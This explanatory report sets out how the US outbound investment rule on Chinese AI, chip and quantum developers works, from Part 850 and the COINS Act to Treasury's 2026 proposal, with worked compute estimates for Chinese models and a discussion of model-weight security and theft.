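# The US outbound investment rule on AI and the security of model weights

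## What the rule is and what model weights are

The outbound investment rule is a set of US Treasury regulations that limits American investment abroad. Since 2 January 2025 it has barred some American investments in Chinese companies working on artificial intelligence, advanced chips or quantum computing, and has required investors to report others. Treasury calls it the Outbound Investment Security Program, and its text is in Part 850 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. On 22 October 2026 Treasury proposed a broader replacement, which would ban American investment in Chinese developers of any AI system.

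The rule covers US investment in Chinese AI developers. A separate concern is that those developers, or the Chinese state, might copy American models outright. Judging whether limits on investment could help prevent this requires knowing what could be copied.

### Model weights

A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, converts text into numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers stored in the model, called weights, and calculates a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. The weights start out random, and programmers don't set them by hand. During training, a computer gives the model some text, measures how far its prediction was from the word that actually followed, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After training on hundreds of billions of words, the weights encode nearly all of the model's abilities. The code that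 runs them is short by comparison, and much of it is common knowledge among engineers, so whoever has the weights has the model for most practical purposes.

Model weights are also easy to carry. OpenAI's GPT-3, described in 2020 and small by 2026 standards, has 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 350 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

That gap between the cost of making weights and the cost of copying them is what makes a copy worth stealing. The developer has paid for the chips, the electricity, the data, the staff and all the experiments that failed. A thief pays only for machines to run the result. The original stays where it was, so the owner may not notice the loss, and nothing the owner does afterwards will switch the copy off. Most commercial developers keep their best models closed: customers send requests to the developer's servers and never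 receive the weights. This lets the developer refuse some requests, keep records and cut off abusers. A copy on someone else's machines escapes all of that, and its holder can train it further until it no longer refuses anything. Weight security means preventing people whom the developer has not authorised from copying or using the weights of a closed model. (The problem does not arise for open-weight models, whose developers publish the file for anyone to download.)

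A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the rival sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, often through the same paid service that other customers use, and trains its own model to give similar answers. The resulting model has different weights, and it tends to be good at whatever the questions covered and weaker elsewhere. The rival also needs a reasonably capable model to start from and computing power for the training. Securing the servers that store the original weights does not prevent distillation, but a developer can look for accounts that send suspicious volumes of questions.

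A developer also has its own methods, which include how it chooses and cleans its data, which network designs it tried and dropped, and how it keeps a training run going across thousands of chips when some fail. This know-how is in internal documents and in people's heads, and an engineer who changes employers takes some of it along. A company that has learned the methods but doesn't have the weights must still buy or rent the chips and do the training itself.

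Money can pay for training runs, salaries and queries to a rival's model, but it cannot buy the weights of a closed model because the developer does not sell them.

### Training compute

The rule in force sorts AI systems partly by what they are for and partly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. People write these totals as powers of ten. 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, so it is a hundred times 10^23.

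Engineers have a rule of thumb for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of word fragments in the training text)

The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each fragment of text. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in roughly four more operations when the computer works out the correction. GPT-3 has 1.75 × 10^11 weights and trained on about 3 × 10^11 fragments, which gives about 3 × 10^23 operations.

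Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, not the number a chip performs each second. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need 10^10 seconds, or more than three hundred years, to perform 10^25 operations. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take about twelve days.

### Outbound control and inbound screening

The United States began screening inbound investment before outbound investment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), an interagency body called the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews a small share of foreign investments, mostly mergers and acquisitions that could put an American business under foreign control. If a Chinese company bought control of an American AI developer, it could tell the staff to explain their methods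 or simply to hand over the model weights. Inbound screening can therefore directly prevent a foreign buyer from obtaining an American model.

Outbound investment controls cover money leaving the United States. When an American fund buys shares in a Chinese AI developer, its money goes to China, and its knowledge of how to build companies may go with it. The fund normally has no model weights to transfer, and the Chinese developer's own weights stay where they are. A joint venture is less clear-cut because an American developer could contribute technology as well as cash, though it would then be sharing its model by choice.

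CFIUS reviews deals one at a time, but the outbound programme has no case-by-case review, as the Congressional Research Service points out. The rule describes categories of deal, and the investor has to work out which category a deal falls into. Some members of Congress had wanted individual review of outbound investments as well, an idea nicknamed "reverse CFIUS".

Congress considered outbound limits in 2018, when it strengthened CFIUS. After pressure from business, it weakened or dropped them and tightened export controls instead. Export controls restrict sending goods, software and technical knowledge out of the country, so they come closer to covering the transfer of a weights file than a rule about buying shares does.

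### From executive order to proposed rule

The programme began on 9 August 2023 with an executive order, *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (Biden, 2023). In it, Biden declared a national emergency and told Treasury to write regulations requiring Americans to report deals that "may contribute" to the threat he identified and banning deals that posed a "particularly acute" one. The order listed only China, together with Hong Kong and Macau, as a country of concern.

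The U.S. Department of the Treasury consulted twice on the rule. It received 60 letters on an outline published with the order, and more than 40 on a full draft in June 2024. According to its own chronology, Treasury issued the final rule on 28 October 2024. The text appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 15 November as *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), and took effect on 2 January 2025.

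All this rested on emergency powers, and a national emergency lapses unless the president renews it every year. President Trump has renewed this one. The latest notice, the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries* (2026), extends it for a year from 9 August 2026.

Congress gave the programme its own statutory basis on 18 December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. The act adds the programme to the Defense Production Act of 1950, and its provisions last seven years. It covers more countries, including Russia and Iran, and more fields of technology, but leaves the technical definitions to Treasury. Investors' duties did not change on the day the act passed. Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2026) reported that Treasury confirmed soon afterwards that the January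 2025 regulations remained in effect. Treasury has 450 days from the act's passage, until 13 March 2027, to write new ones.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury released the proposed text, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), on 22 October 2026. It would replace Part 850 with a new Part 851, though Part 850 would still govern conduct that took place while it was in force. The largest change for AI is a flat ban on investment in covered Chinese developers of any "super intelligence system" (SI system), a term that covers AI systems of every kind despite its name. Treasury would no longer sort systems by purpose and training compute.

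The proposed changes are not yet binding. As of 5 December 2026, Treasury has not issued a final version, and comments are due by 7 December. The existing framework, Part 850, stays in effect while Treasury finishes its work, as the law firm Wiley noted on 5 November in *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026). An American considering buying a stake in a Chinese AI company therefore still has to apply the tests that Treasury settled in 2024.

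It is harder to say how long that will last. In ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026), an Associated Press report, former US trade official Ryan Majerus called the proposal the first step in "a fairly long process". Treasury has 96 days between the close of comments and the statutory deadline. Last time it needed 85, from 4 August to 28 October 2024, so the timetable is tight but has a precedent. However, the new proposal reaches much further, and the final text could differ from the draft.

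### What the rule is for

The rule's purpose has hardly changed since 2023. In his executive order that year, President Biden found that countries of concern threaten the United States when they advance in sensitive technologies critical to military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and that some American investments risk making the threat worse. He gave better weapons and codebreaking as examples of what those advances could bring. The programme is meant to slow them by withholding American money and the other benefits that come with it.

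In the final rule, the U.S. Department of the Treasury gives two reasons for treating a stake in a commercial software company as a military matter. First, private companies now develop and finance much of the technology on which the next generation of military and surveillance systems will depend. Second, the governments in question seek to direct companies to obtain technology for national security purposes and to compel them to share it with the armed forces and security services. If so, the state can draw on a commercial laboratory's progress whenever it wants. Treasury adds that American investment is often worth more than the sum invested because it brings "intangible benefits" such as standing and contacts.

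Congress worded the aim slightly differently in the COINS Act, citing a foreign adversary's military modernisation, surveillance state and human rights abuses. *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026) reprints a press release in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the 2026 proposal as a way to stop adversaries using American investment to develop critical technologies. In each version, the danger is something a foreign country builds with American help.

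Protecting American models is not among these aims. The executive order does not mention model weights or the theft of an American company's technology. Its description of the threat includes a remark that countries of concern strengthen their armed forces partly by "acquiring and diverting the world's cutting-edge technologies". That phrase could cover stolen weights, but the instructions that follow are all about investments. When Treasury reports on whether the programme works, the order requires it to consider how far the countries of concern have advanced in the covered technologies and what the reported deals show about flows of capital, but not to count what American companies have lost.

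Treasury's background statement in the final rule gives the same reasons and does not mention American weights either. One commenter on the 2024 draft did raise leakage, stressing how important and difficult it is to counter the unwanted transfer of emerging technologies. Since 2016, some members of Congress have worried that American investment in China carries technology and know-how with it, according to the Congressional Research Service. China has long required foreign firms to transfer technology to local ones as a condition of selling there. Outbound investment controls therefore have some connection with keeping American technology at home. But unlike a developer whose weights are stolen, the companies in those cases agreed to transfer their technology, however reluctantly.

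The Treasury Department's outbound investment rule is meant to keep US investors from helping Chinese developers build their own AI models. It might also protect the weights of American models, if developers with less money are less able to steal them, but it might give those developers a stronger reason to try.

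## Who and which deals the rule covers

Five questions determine whether the rule in force applies to an American's investment in a Chinese AI developer. Is the investor a US person? Is the company a covered foreign person, with the Chinese ties and the kind of work that the rule specifies? Is the deal a covered type? Does an exception apply? What did the investor know at the time, or what would a careful investor have found out? If the rule applies, the kind of AI system the company develops determines whether the investor must drop the deal or only report it.

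Investors have to answer these questions themselves, because Treasury does not review deals one by one. It also does not intend to publish a list of covered companies, according to US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). An investor who reports a deal gets an acknowledgement of receipt and should not expect further confirmation. Treasury does rule on individual deals when an investor asks for a national interest exemption, but investors cannot use that process to find out whether the rule applies.

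The COINS Act should help investors a little more. It directs Treasury to create a process for confidential feedback on proposed investments, according to Latham & Watkins' *Congress Enacts Changes to Outbound Investment Security Program* (2025). Another law firm, Mayer Brown, describes that feedback as non-binding.

### The investor and the Chinese company

US persons include citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. A Chinese executive visiting California for a week is a US person for that week. A foreign subsidiary of an American company is not a US person, but the parent company has duties relating to what the subsidiary does.

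The company receiving the money is normally a covered foreign person if it has the necessary ties to China and does work that the rule covers. A company has those ties if it is incorporated or headquartered in China, Hong Kong or Macau, has its principal place of business there, or is controlled by the Chinese government. A company based elsewhere also counts as Chinese if Chinese persons together hold at least half of its shares, its votes or the voting power on its board. The US Treasury gives the example of a company outside China with ten directors, which counts as Chinese because six of them are Chinese citizens without US citizenship or residence.

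The company must also do the covered work itself. A Chinese retailer that buys an AI system does not count as having developed one. A subsidiary also does not become a covered foreign person just because its owner is one. An American could therefore invest in the warehouse business of a Chinese AI group, as long as the money was not meant for the AI developer.

A holding company outside China becomes a covered foreign person if covered Chinese companies account for more than half of its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating costs, and it has a stake in those companies, a seat on their boards or power over their management. The investor adds up the contributions of all the Chinese companies that account for at least $50,000 each, but has to total each of the four measures separately. If one Chinese company supplies 30 per cent of a holding company's net income and another supplies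 21 per cent, the 51 per cent total means the holding company is covered. If the first instead accounts for 30 per cent of the holding company's capital spending, the two figures cannot be added and the holding company is not covered.

### The types of deal

The final rule of the U.S. Department of the Treasury lists six types of "covered transaction":

- buying shares in a covered foreign person, or a right to acquire them later, such as convertible debt
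- converting that right into shares, if the investor acquired it on or after 2 January 2025
- lending money on terms that give the lender a share of profits, a right to appoint directors or similar powers
- acquiring, leasing or developing land, operations or other assets in China, where the investor knows or plans that this will create a covered foreign person or involve a Chinese person in covered work
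- entering a joint venture with a Chinese person, anywhere in the world, that will do covered work
- becoming a limited partner in a foreign fund that is likely to invest in Chinese AI, chips or quantum technology, if the fund then makes a deal that the rule would cover for an American

The fourth type includes opening a new subsidiary in China. The limited partner in the sixth type supplies money to a fund and lets the fund's managers choose the investments. The rule needs no matching provision for American funds because they are US persons and must obey the rule directly.

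Convertible debt can require two reports, one when the investor buys it and another when it converts into shares. Treasury considered dropping the second report to save investors work, but kept it to see how often such debt converts. The rule does not cover ordinary loans. It also does not cover the work of a bank that only transfers money for someone else's deal, or of an investment bank that helps a Chinese company sell shares without acquiring any itself.

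An investor cannot avoid the rule by investing through a shell company. An American who buys shares in a genuine business, knowing that it owns a Chinese AI developer, has not made a covered deal for that reason alone. But if the business states in its prospectus that it is raising money partly to fund the developer, the purchase is an indirect investment in the developer and the rule applies.

### The exceptions

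The exception for listed shares covers any publicly traded security, on any exchange and in any currency. An American may therefore buy shares in a Chinese AI developer on the Hong Kong stock exchange even if the rule would prohibit buying shares in the same company privately.

Bankers were unsure how far the exception went when a listed company issued new shares. Treasury published seven more answers on 23 December 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *New guidance on OISP's publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* (2026). *Updated FAQs on Publicly Traded Securities Exception to Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) reports that one of them confirmed that the exception includes follow-on offerings, in which a listed company sells more stock. This is a significant opening because the buyers' money in a follow-on offering usually goes to the developer, which receives nothing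 when one shareholder sells to another.

The rule also exempts a limited partner's commitment of up to $2 million to a foreign fund. A larger commitment is exempt only if the investor has a binding contractual assurance that the fund will not use the money for a deal the rule would prohibit or make reportable. One option in the 2024 draft would have set the ceiling at $1 million, with no exemption for larger commitments.

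Investors lose the exceptions for listed shares and fund stakes if they obtain more than the standard protections of a minority shareholder. Those protections include the power to block a sale of the whole company and the right to buy new shares to maintain their percentage. The rule does not list a board seat among them. Treasury wants to separate passive investors, who supply mainly money, from those who also help to run or promote a company.

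Another exception covers transactions within a corporate group. An American parent may fund work by its foreign subsidiary that the rule does not cover, and may maintain covered work that the subsidiary was already doing before 2 January 2025. An American company that had an AI laboratory in Beijing in 2024 could therefore keep funding the laboratory's existing work, but the exception would not apply to a new line of covered research.

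Investors may also honour binding commitments that they made to funds before that date, even if the funds call for the money later. But the rule can apply to a purchase of shares in a particular company that closes after the rule took effect, even if the agreement was signed earlier. An American may also buy out every Chinese holder of a company, provided that the company is no longer a covered foreign person afterwards.

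### What the investor knew

The rule applies only if the US person knows the relevant facts, but "knowledge" is defined broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable and "reason to know". An investor who fails to make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" may be treated as knowing whatever that inquiry would have revealed.

Treasury judges an investor's inquiry on all the circumstances, including what the investor asked the company, which written assurances the investor sought, and whether the answers matched public information and commercial databases. Evasive replies count as a warning sign, and deliberately avoiding the facts counts against the investor. A written assurance from the company helps, but Treasury may still find the inquiry inadequate. If a proper inquiry finds no sign of covered work, the investor may go ahead, and the deal stays outside the rule even if the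 company was doing such work.

This leaves a practical weakness, because the company seeking investment holds much of the evidence. An outsider may have no independent way to check how much computing power a Chinese developer used to train a model, or who its intended customers are. The US Treasury accepts that some facts will be hard to establish and suggests contractual assurances for such cases.

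The test applies at the time of the deal. Suppose an American fund buys shares in a Chinese translation company that starts training large AI models two years later. The fund has no duty to monitor the company or sell its shares, unless it knew or should have known when it invested that the change was highly probable. If an investor actually learns after a deal that the rule would have covered it had the investor known the facts at the time, the investor has 30 days to report it. This duty extends to deals that the rule would have prohibited, and reporting one does not stop Treasury from finding that the investor knew the facts at the time of the deal.

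### Foreign subsidiaries and American executives

The rule applies even when an American company invests through a foreign company it controls. The American company must report any deal by this "controlled foreign entity" that would be notifiable if an American made it. It must also take "all reasonable steps" to prevent deals that would be prohibited. Treasury's examples include written agreements with the subsidiary, staff training and audits.

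Control usually means holding more than half of the votes in a company or on its board. In a chain of companies, the rule widens its coverage by treating all the votes held by a controlled company as belonging to the company that controls it. Suppose that an American company has 60 per cent of the votes in company B, and B has 60 per cent of the votes in company C. Because the American company controls B, the rule attributes all of B's 60 per cent to it, so it controls C as well, even though multiplying the two holdings gives only 36 per cent. If it held only 50 per cent of B, it would not control B, and the holdings would be multiplied. Its share of C would then be 30 per cent, which is not enough for control.

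Fund managers can control a fund without supplying most of its money. The rule treats a fund's general partner or investment adviser as its parent, so an American firm that manages a foreign fund may be responsible for the fund's deals even if all the investors are foreign.

Under a separate provision, Americans in senior positions at foreign firms that no American controls may not "knowingly direct" a deal that would be prohibited for an American. An American who sits on such a firm's investment committee and votes for such a deal breaks the rule. An American accountant at the firm who checks the target's finances does not, unless the accountant also has authority over the decision. Committee members can avoid breaking the rule by staying out of the negotiations, the documents and the decision, and the firm may then go ahead without them. Under the rule in force, this restriction does not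 cover deals that are only notifiable.

### Dealings without an investment

The six types of covered transaction all involve a stake, an investor's rights, a joint venture or the development of a business in China. The rule therefore leaves out most other ways an American might help a Chinese AI developer.

The rule does not cover technology licences unless they form part of one of those transactions. The US Treasury confirms this for licensing, consulting and procurement contracts, but adds that nobody may use them to evade the rule. Calling a payment for shares a licence fee would be an obvious example.

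The rule also does not cover employment. An American engineer may work for a Chinese developer, including one in which Americans may not invest, and may accept shares or options as pay. The engineer would need to take care only after gaining authority over the developer's own investments.

The list of covered transactions does not include research collaborations or cloud services. An agreement between two laboratories to share data and publish together is therefore outside the rule if neither invests in the other. Joint ventures are on the list, but the rule does not define the term, so a collaboration with its own budget and management could be a borderline case. The rule does not cover an American cloud company renting out computing power from a data centre in Virginia, because the company acquires no stake in its customer.

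Building or acquiring a data centre in China, however, might be a covered transaction if the purpose is to let a local developer train a covered AI system. In a similar example from Treasury, an American acquires land in China so that an unrelated Chinese company can make more of certain advanced chips. That purchase is covered even though the American buys no shares in the chipmaker.

The outbound investment rule would not stop an American company from handing over technology under an ordinary contract, but other rules might. Export controls, for example, apply separately and may require approval for a licence or a shipment of equipment.

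### Reporting, penalties and the first fine

An investor in a notifiable transaction has 30 days after completion to file a report. The report must include the value of the deal, the commercial reason for it, the resulting stake, and a description of the Chinese company's covered work and known customers. The investor must keep a copy and the supporting documents for ten years.

Treasury's first penalty under the rule was a $200,000 fine for a missing report. It fined Amidi, LLC, the parent of the organisation behind the start-up investor Plug and Play. According to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026), a Chinese fund that Amidi controlled invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a private Shanghai company, on 19 April 2025. Treasury issued the penalty in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October, according to Simpson Thacher's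 *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty for Violation of the Outbound Investment Security*.

The case covers most steps of the test. Amidi was the US person, and the fund was its controlled foreign entity. Noematrix was a covered foreign person because it is Chinese and develops AI for robots, and AI for controlling robots is a notifiable category. The fund bought into a private company, so the exception for listed shares did not apply. Amidi therefore had to report the deal by 19 May 2025 but did not. The rule depends on who controls the investor as well as where the money starts, so it applied even though a Chinese fund was investing in a Chinese company and the money may never have crossed a border.

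Treasury found the deal through its own market monitoring, so investors have reason not to assume that small, unreported deals will go unnoticed. It is unclear from one case, however, how many others the department has missed.

The maximum civil penalty is the greater of a fixed sum and twice the value of the deal. When Treasury issued the rule, the fixed sum was $368,136. Twice the Noematrix investment is $184,956, so the fixed sum applied. Amidi paid about 54 per cent of it, which was still more than double the amount invested. Treasury published an inflation adjustment in January 2025, so the true maximum was probably slightly higher. For a $100 million deal, the maximum would be $200 million.

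A wilful violation is a crime, with a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Treasury can also force an investor to sell what it acquired in a prohibited transaction. Investors who report their own violations can expect some credit, but Treasury considers when they reported and whether it already knew.

### Benchmark and Manus

The nationality tests are harder to apply when a company moves to another country. Manus, a start-up founded in China, makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks for its user. The American venture capital firm Benchmark invested in Manus, and Treasury began a review that had become public by May 2025. Treasury struggled to justify the review after Manus moved its legal home to Singapore, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*.

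A move to Singapore does not automatically take a company outside the rule. If Chinese citizens still hold at least half of the shares, votes or board power, the company remains Chinese under the rule. Coverage depends on the company's status when the American invested, so a later move does not undo an earlier covered deal. But a founder could move the company first and raise money afterwards. If its headquarters and senior managers were in Singapore and its owners were mostly non-Chinese, the company could fall outside the rule while its engineers kept working in China.

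In December 2025 the American company Meta announced that it was buying Manus. China's commerce ministry said the following month that it would examine the sale. Under the US outbound investment rule, a full purchase could qualify for the buyout exception if it removed every Chinese holder and the company was no longer a covered foreign person afterward. The rule permits this because an American company would then own the business rather than help a Chinese company grow.

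### Who the proposed rule would cover

The proposed rule would make it harder for companies to avoid coverage by relocating. Under the current text, the power to direct a company's management makes that company Chinese only if the Chinese government holds that power. The proposal would extend this to power held by any Chinese company, citizen or permanent resident, whether through shares, a contract or other means. A Singapore company run by its Chinese founder could be covered even if non-Chinese investors owned most of it.

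The proposal would also widen "principal place of business" to include the place where a company mainly does its business, wherever its formal headquarters is. Rhodium Group thinks Treasury probably wants to prevent a repeat of Manus. The change could determine whether the rule covers a company whose managers had moved but whose engineers and operations had stayed in China.

In the COINS Act, Congress defined a covered foreign person to include those "subject to the direction or control" of an entity in a country of concern, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. The act also replaces the calculation based on a holding company's revenue and spending with a 50 per cent ownership test, though Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) finds it unclear whether this will make a material difference.

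Investors would find an ownership test easier to apply than the wider test. A share register shows who owns a company, but a private agreement that lets a minority founder choose the managers may not appear in any public record. The wider test would therefore close a gap but leave investors less sure which companies they may invest in.

Americans at foreign firms would also have to report some deals. The COINS Act extends "knowingly directing" to notifiable deals, and the law firm Steptoe expected this to create a duty to report them. Treasury has now proposed that duty. An American executive at a European company, for example, would personally have to report a notifiable deal that he or she knowingly directed.

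The current rule prohibits an otherwise notifiable deal if the target is on certain government lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign companies subject to special export restrictions. The proposal would also add the 1260H list, which names companies that the US Defense Department considers Chinese military companies, and would apply the ban if an affiliate or subsidiary of the target is on that list, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026).

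This would make little difference to investment in AI developers, because the proposed flat ban would leave no notifiable AI deals for the list to prohibit. It would matter more for makers of less advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, because investments in them would otherwise remain notifiable.

The proposal would still exempt investments of $50,000 or less and many financial investments, including stock market purchases, Paul Wiseman and Didi Tang of the Associated Press reported. The Noematrix investment was above $50,000, and under the proposed rule Amidi would have had to prevent it rather than report it.

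## Which AI systems the rule covers

Under the current rule, the purpose and training compute of a Chinese developer's AI systems determine whether an American may invest in the company and whether they must report the deal. One covered system brings the company under the rule, however harmless its other products are.

### What counts as an AI system

U.S. Treasury's *AI system* (2024), section 850.202 of the rule, defines the term in two parts. The first describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. The system must take in data about a real or virtual environment, build a model from that data by automated analysis, and use the model to reach a result. Both a spam filter and a chatbot fit this description. The second part adds any software, hardware or tool that runs "in whole or in part" on such a system. A phone app that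 passes its users' questions to another company's chatbot is therefore also an AI system, even if the app's maker has never trained a model.

Paul, Weiss' *Treasury Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Restrict US Outbound Investment* traces the definition of an AI system in Treasury's 2024 draft to Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the rule still uses its wording.

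The US-China Business Council (2024), which represents American companies that do business in China, asked Treasury to delete the second part of the definition. That would have removed products built on AI models but kept the models themselves. Treasury kept the second part. Its effect is limited because the rule in force covers a company that develops an AI system only if the system also serves a listed purpose or exceeds a compute threshold. For example, an American can invest freely in a Chinese company whose small AI model suggests recipes.

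The rule also defines "develop" broadly. The term covers every stage before serial production, including substantial changes to an existing design, so a company can count as developing an AI system even if it didn't train one from scratch.

### The listed uses

Pillsbury's *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions* sets out the prohibited AI categories, and U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* contains the full text of both lists. In condensed form, they are:

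| The Chinese company develops an AI system that is... | The investment is... |
|---|---|
| designed exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use, or intended by the company for such use | prohibited |
| trained with more than 10^25 operations | prohibited |
| trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | prohibited |
| designed for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use, but outside the prohibited categories | notifiable |
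| intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | notifiable |
| trained with more than 10^23 operations | notifiable |

If a system fits both a prohibited and a notifiable category, the prohibition applies. The rule's examples of military use include picking targets, simulating combat, designing weapons and maintaining combat systems. Its examples for intelligence and surveillance include image recognition and location tracking. Those techniques are common in ordinary software, and they lead to a prohibition only when the system is for government intelligence or mass surveillance.

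"Exclusively" applies to the design of a system and "intends" to the plans of the company that makes it. If a Chinese company builds image-recognition software that can only pick out targets for armed drones, the design makes the investment prohibited, whatever the company says about its plans. If it builds software that recognises vehicles of all kinds and sells most copies to car parks, the design is not exclusively military. The investment is still prohibited if the company also means to supply an army unit, because one intended military use is enough.

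Few systems seem likely to fall between those two cases. For example, a company might build navigation software to military specifications but intend to sell it only to land surveyors. An investment in that company would be notifiable. But an investor would have to take the company's word about its intentions or infer them from contracts, advertisements and government tenders.

A test of intention works poorly for general-purpose language models, whose developers may have no particular customer in mind. An army can also adopt a model that the developer never meant it to have. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, a model whose weights the American company Meta had published. If a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights and has no military plans for them, the purpose tests may not apply, and whether the rule covers the model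 would then depend on training compute alone.

In the robot category, the rule does not define "control of robotic systems," as Rhodium Group points out. The phrase was clear enough in the case of Noematrix, the Shanghai company involved in Treasury's first fine, which makes AI for robots. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a maker of smart vacuum cleaners.

### Where AI built for hacking falls

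Among the listed uses, penetration testing is the closest to stealing model weights. Penetration testers attack a computer system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. The methods work just as well without permission, so an AI tool that can break into a client's servers might also break into the servers where an American developer keeps its weights.

An American may still finance a Chinese company that builds such a tool, or cybersecurity software generally, as long as the investor reports the deal to Treasury and no prohibited category applies. The executive order behind the rule describes a threat from China's military, intelligence, surveillance and "cyber-enabled capabilities". The rule's list of prohibited uses covers the first three but has no separate entry for cyber.

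The investment becomes prohibited if the company intends its hacking tool for the armed forces or for government intelligence work. A tool for breaking into American laboratories on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence agency, would surely qualify. The rule is harder to apply when a security company also has other customers. Documents leaked in February 2024 from i-Soon, a private Shanghai contractor, described hacking for Chinese police, intelligence and military clients. Before the leak, an outside investor might have thought i-Soon was only a cybersecurity company.

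Much of the ability to hack also comes from general programming skill. A developer may train a model to write and repair software, with no intention of using it for attacks, and find that it is good at discovering security flaws. The rule applies based on what the developer intends, and doesn't require anyone to test what the model can do. If the model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, an investment in that developer is at most notifiable.

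### How Treasury chose the thresholds

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's first outline, in 2023, sorted AI systems by purpose. Its full draft, in June 2024, introduced compute thresholds and offered alternatives for comment. The general prohibition could begin at 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 operations, the one for biological data at 10^23 or 10^24, and the duty to report at 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25. WilmerHale (2024) compares the draft with the final text, in which Treasury chose 10^25 for the general prohibition, 10^24 for biological data and 10^23 for reporting.

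Treasury's choice of thresholds made a large difference. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model released in December 2024, took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Under the lowest prohibition threshold Treasury considered, investment in its developer would have been prohibited on compute alone. If Treasury had chosen the highest thresholds for both prohibition and reporting, the model's training compute would not have brought the developer under the rule at all.

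The biological category covers models trained on DNA, RNA or protein sequences. These models can help design medicines, but officials worry that they could also help design pathogens or toxins. xTrimoPGLM, a protein model from the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University, has 100 billion weights and was trained on about a trillion fragments of protein sequence, which comes to about 6 × 10^23 operations. Investment in its developer is notifiable under the biological threshold that Treasury adopted, but would have been prohibited under the lower one.

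Treasury did not adopt either of the computing thresholds in Executive Order 14110, which required American developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained on biological data. Treasury's general prohibition starts at 10^25 operations, ten times lower, and its prohibition for biological models starts at 10^24, ten times higher.

In the final rule, the U.S. Department of the Treasury describes its general approach as a balance between limiting unintended consequences and avoiding loopholes. The thresholds fit that description. A low reporting threshold requires some paperwork from investors and gives the government information about the market, whereas a low prohibition threshold would have stopped deals. The 2023 executive order had also reserved prohibition for "particularly acute" threats. It is harder to see why a threat should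 become acute at 10^25 in particular. There is no known change in what models can do at that point, and powers of ten are convenient places to set a threshold. The European Union's AI Act uses the same number, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk".

### Estimating a model's training compute

In symbols, the rule of thumb that gave the figure for GPT-3 is:

C = 6 × N × D

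C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Many recent Chinese models are divided into parts called experts, only a few of which process any given token. For these models, N should count only the weights active for each token, because the other weights add no operations.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

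6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a third of the prohibition threshold and 33 times the reporting threshold. Based on compute alone, an investment in DeepSeek was therefore notifiable but not prohibited. An investor who put all 671 billion weights into the formula would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the deal was prohibited.

DeepSeek's technical report allows a rough check of the estimate using chip time. It gives about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training run, or 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. For the estimate to be right, each chip must have averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The chips, Nvidia H800s, can perform about 10^15 a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work. The required average is believable because chips in large training runs spend much of their time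 waiting for data or for each other.

The same calculation works for three Chinese models from the first half of 2026 whose developers published the numbers. Moonshot AI made Kimi K2.5 by training an earlier model on about 15 trillion more tokens, and the total here includes both rounds of training. Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, made GLM-5.

| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
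|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 32 billion | about 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | more than 32 trillion | at least 9.4 × 10^24 |

By this estimate, the first three are below the prohibition threshold, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro is too close to it to classify. It would cross the threshold at 34 trillion tokens, which "more than 32 trillion" does not rule out. The formula also leaves out some arithmetic, such as relating distant parts of a long text to each other, so its error could easily be larger than the remaining gap.

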